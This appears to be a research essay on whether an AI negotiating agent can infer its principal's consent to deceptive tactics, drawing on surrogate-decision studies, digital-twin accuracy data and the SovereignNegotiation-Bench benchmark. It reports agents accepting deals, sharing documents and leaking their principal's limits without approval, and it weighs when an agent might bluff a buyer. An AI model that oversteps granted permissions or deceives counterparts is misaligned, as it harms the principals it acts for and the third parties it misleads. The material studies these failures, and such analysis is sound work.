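A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Across all four decisions, the surrogates agreed with the patients 76.5% of the time, but kappa was never higher than 0.18 and was slightly below zero for the last decision.

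A simple rule can do as well as a relative even when the answers aren't so one-sided. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) devised one from opinion surveys. It predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and otherwise don't. The only information it uses about the patient is the prognosis. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, compared with 78.4% for surrogates in the same scenarios. These scenarios were easier than average.

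This result led to proposals for a "patient preference predictor". As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* recounts, Annette Rid and David Wendler suggested in 2014 that researchers survey many people about their background, values and treatment choices, and use the results to predict what similar patients would want. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports the first version built with machine learning, using data on 1,811 people in Switzerland. It predicted whether they would want resuscitation with up to 70.6% accuracy, better than their partners' predictions. That accuracy has to be judged against how many people wanted resuscitation, since always guessing "yes" would score 67% if two-thirds did.

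Representatives may make mistakes for one of the same reasons relatives do. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people want to respect their partner's wishes but can't entirely put their own aside. In the leasing exercise, students bargaining for a company likewise tended to use questionable tactics more if they personally found them acceptable.

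The comparison with medicine is imperfect in several ways, some of which make the representative's job harder. A broker may have known the owner for only a few days, whereas a spouse may have known the patient for decades. Owners also have more reason than patients to hide what they would allow, because admitting that they would allow false promises is more embarrassing than refusing a ventilator.

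Other differences make guessing harder to justify. Relatives guess because the patient can't speak, but the representative can phone the van's owner. Doctors also often lack a safe default. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* points out that doctors could simply choose the best treatment if one were clearly best, but often none is, which is why patients' values matter. The representative has a safe default, which is not to deceive the buyer. This may cost the owner some money, but the representative can still bargain hard and keep the reservation price private. And a patient's decision mainly affects the patient, whereas deception in the van sale harms the buyer, when only the owner has agreed to it.

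### Language models as predictors of individuals

An AI agent could read everything the owner has written, which might give it an advantage over a broker. Companies already sell "digital twins", language models given detailed information about a real person and meant to answer as that person would. An early study of twins built from two-hour interviews reported a relative accuracy of 85%. Relative accuracy is the twin's accuracy divided by how consistently people repeat their own answers, so it doesn't mean that 85% of the answers were right. In another study, relative accuracy was 88% and plain accuracy was 72%.

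Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test of digital twins in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared people with their twins on 164 new outcomes in 19 studies. Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale's range, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.83.

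| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The 500 answers made hardly any difference to accuracy. They helped more with ranking people, but a correlation of 0.20 is about as informative as the weaker personality traits. The representative also needs more than a ranking, because a model could correctly judge one owner to be more tolerant of invented bids than another and still be wrong about whether either would allow one.

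The twins' answers also tended to be closer to those of the same model with no personal information than to those of the people they represented. The twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes. The correlations were weaker for questions where people might want to look good, which suggests that twins may predict consent to lies poorly. But they were stronger for questions about conflict, so it is hard to say how twins would do on negotiation tactics. Peng and colleagues tried newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and none improved much on these results.

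When models do use personal information, they tend to give too much weight to group membership. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) had four models answer survey questions as people with given demographics, and compared their accuracy with that of simple statistical methods, such as a lookup table of the most common answer among similar people. No model predicted individuals' answers better than the best simple method. On questions about values in 63 countries, the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate.

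Chen and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in answers each demographic factor explained. Political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but it explained up to 67% among simulated ones. Stereotyping was at least as strong in the more capable models as in the smallest. In the survey of Canadian and Chinese professionals, nationality explained about 4% of the variation in views of misrepresentation. An AI agent that exaggerated that figure even a fraction as much would base its view of an owner from Harbin mainly on nationality.

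Telling a model to ignore a stereotype may not stop the stereotype from affecting its forecasts. Lyu and colleagues also gave their five models a randomly chosen country for each person, and the models' forecasts moved about a fifth of the way towards the answers typical of that country. They moved just as far when the instructions said that the country was random and unrelated to the person.

The base-rate problem from the stroke study also applies here. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, who found that much of the apparent agreement between models and people comes from models giving the majority's answer. A model's correct prediction that most owners would refuse a false promise may therefore not help predict whether this owner would.

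Some results are more encouraging. In *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026), twins predicted how individuals would rate messages about quitting smoking. They chose the correct category out of five 45% to 49% of the time and outperformed the other methods tested, including models without such detailed personal information. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) examined moral choices about which patient should receive a transplant. Showing language models 20 of a person's decisions hardly improved their predictions of that person's other decisions. But a small neural network trained on the same 20 was right 82% of the time, or 76% when people could also say they were undecided. So a person's past judgements can contain enough information to predict new ones of the same kind, even if language models don't use it well.

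### SovereignNegotiation-Bench

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) introduced SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a benchmark for AI agents that negotiate on people's behalf. It has 1,764 scenarios, such as disputing a hospital bill or selling a used item, in which a simulated principal grants or withholds consent. That consent covers only whether the agent may accept an offer within a certain range and whether it may share certain documents, not whether it may deceive.

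The benchmark treats a false factual claim to the counterpart as a breach of the duty of candour, but the published scores don't include such claims. Liu wrote instructions for a language model to detect them and left the results for a later version. Liu also instructed the model to disregard negotiating positions, so a lie about one's lowest acceptable price would probably not count. An invented rival bid would probably count as a breach even if the principal had agreed to it.

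The scores Liu does report suggest that agents struggle with much simpler permissions. The 17 models tested accepted an offer or shared a document without the required approval in 2% to 23% of scenarios. They revealed their principal's limit in 2% to 80%. For one model, Liu added code that blocked unauthorised agreements. These almost disappeared, but the model kept revealing confidential information because the code didn't check its messages. A ban on deception would be hard to enforce this way for the same reason, since deception nearly always occurs in the messages.

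Researchers could extend the benchmark by giving each simulated principal a list of permitted tactics. For example, a principal might let its agent lie about the lowest price it would accept but not invent a bid. This would test whether agents obey stated permissions, but not whether they can infer unstated ones, because a simulated principal has no views beyond those its designer wrote.

### Hopeless or feasible?

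Plenty of evidence supports the view that the whole inference is hopeless. Relatives who have known a person for decades are wrong roughly a third of the time, and a rule that ignores the individual does equally well. A language model given 500 of a person's answers is barely more accurate than one given no information about that person. Consent also depends on the buyer, the price and the owner's mood, which no survey records.

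A more fundamental objection comes from the debate about patients. Earp and colleagues, in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed training a language model on a patient's own writings. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, replies that if those writings contain evidence of the patient's wishes, it is better to read the evidence itself, with its date and context, and if they don't, the model will fill the gap with patterns from the general population, in a voice that sounds like the patient's. Likewise, if the van's owner wrote in an old email, "I invented an offer once and felt sick about it", the representative should see that email, not a probability derived from it. Marchegiani recommends software that finds such statements and quotes them word for word.

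The case for feasibility begins with evidence that Marchegiani's two options leave out, a person's own earlier decisions. The transplant study's small network used these to predict what each person would decide in new cases, without a statement of what they would decide and without relying on population patterns. An owner's answers about ten tactics might similarly predict an eleventh. A representative also doesn't need to estimate every tactic equally well, because it can ask about the ones that are hard to predict. Predictions are easier where nearly everyone agrees, and *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a review in which surrogates were more accurate in more extreme scenarios.

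Which side is right depends on the tactic. Inference works well enough for the false promise of repair, because almost no owner would allow it. A representative who never makes false promises will be right about nearly every owner without any insight into the particular one. The few owners who would have allowed a false promise lose only a small advantage.

The case for stating a false lowest price is less clear. Whether a 76% chance of consent is high enough depends on how much harm the bluff would do if the owner objected. Suppose the bluff would gain $300, and an owner who objected would pay $1,200 to undo it. Using it without asking is then worthwhile only if the chance of consent is above 1,200 / (1,200 + 300) = 80%, so 76% is too low. The 70% base rate behind the estimate is also invented, and no item on the SINS scale could replace it. A survey of owners could supply a real figure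 fairly cheaply, and if that figure were 90%, inferring consent would be reasonable for most owners. Until then, the representative can refuse to name a lowest price.

The sceptics are right about the invented rival bid, at least for anyone relying on country, occupation and an impression of character. Even people in the same classroom disagree about misrepresentation, so the base rate helps little, and the available clues are too weak and too correlated with each other to make up for it. Only something close to a direct answer from the owner moves the estimate far from 50%. But anyone who can ask the owner about invented bids in general can also ask, "May I tell her that a dealer offered $10,800 this morning?" A yes to that question is consent, so no estimate is needed.
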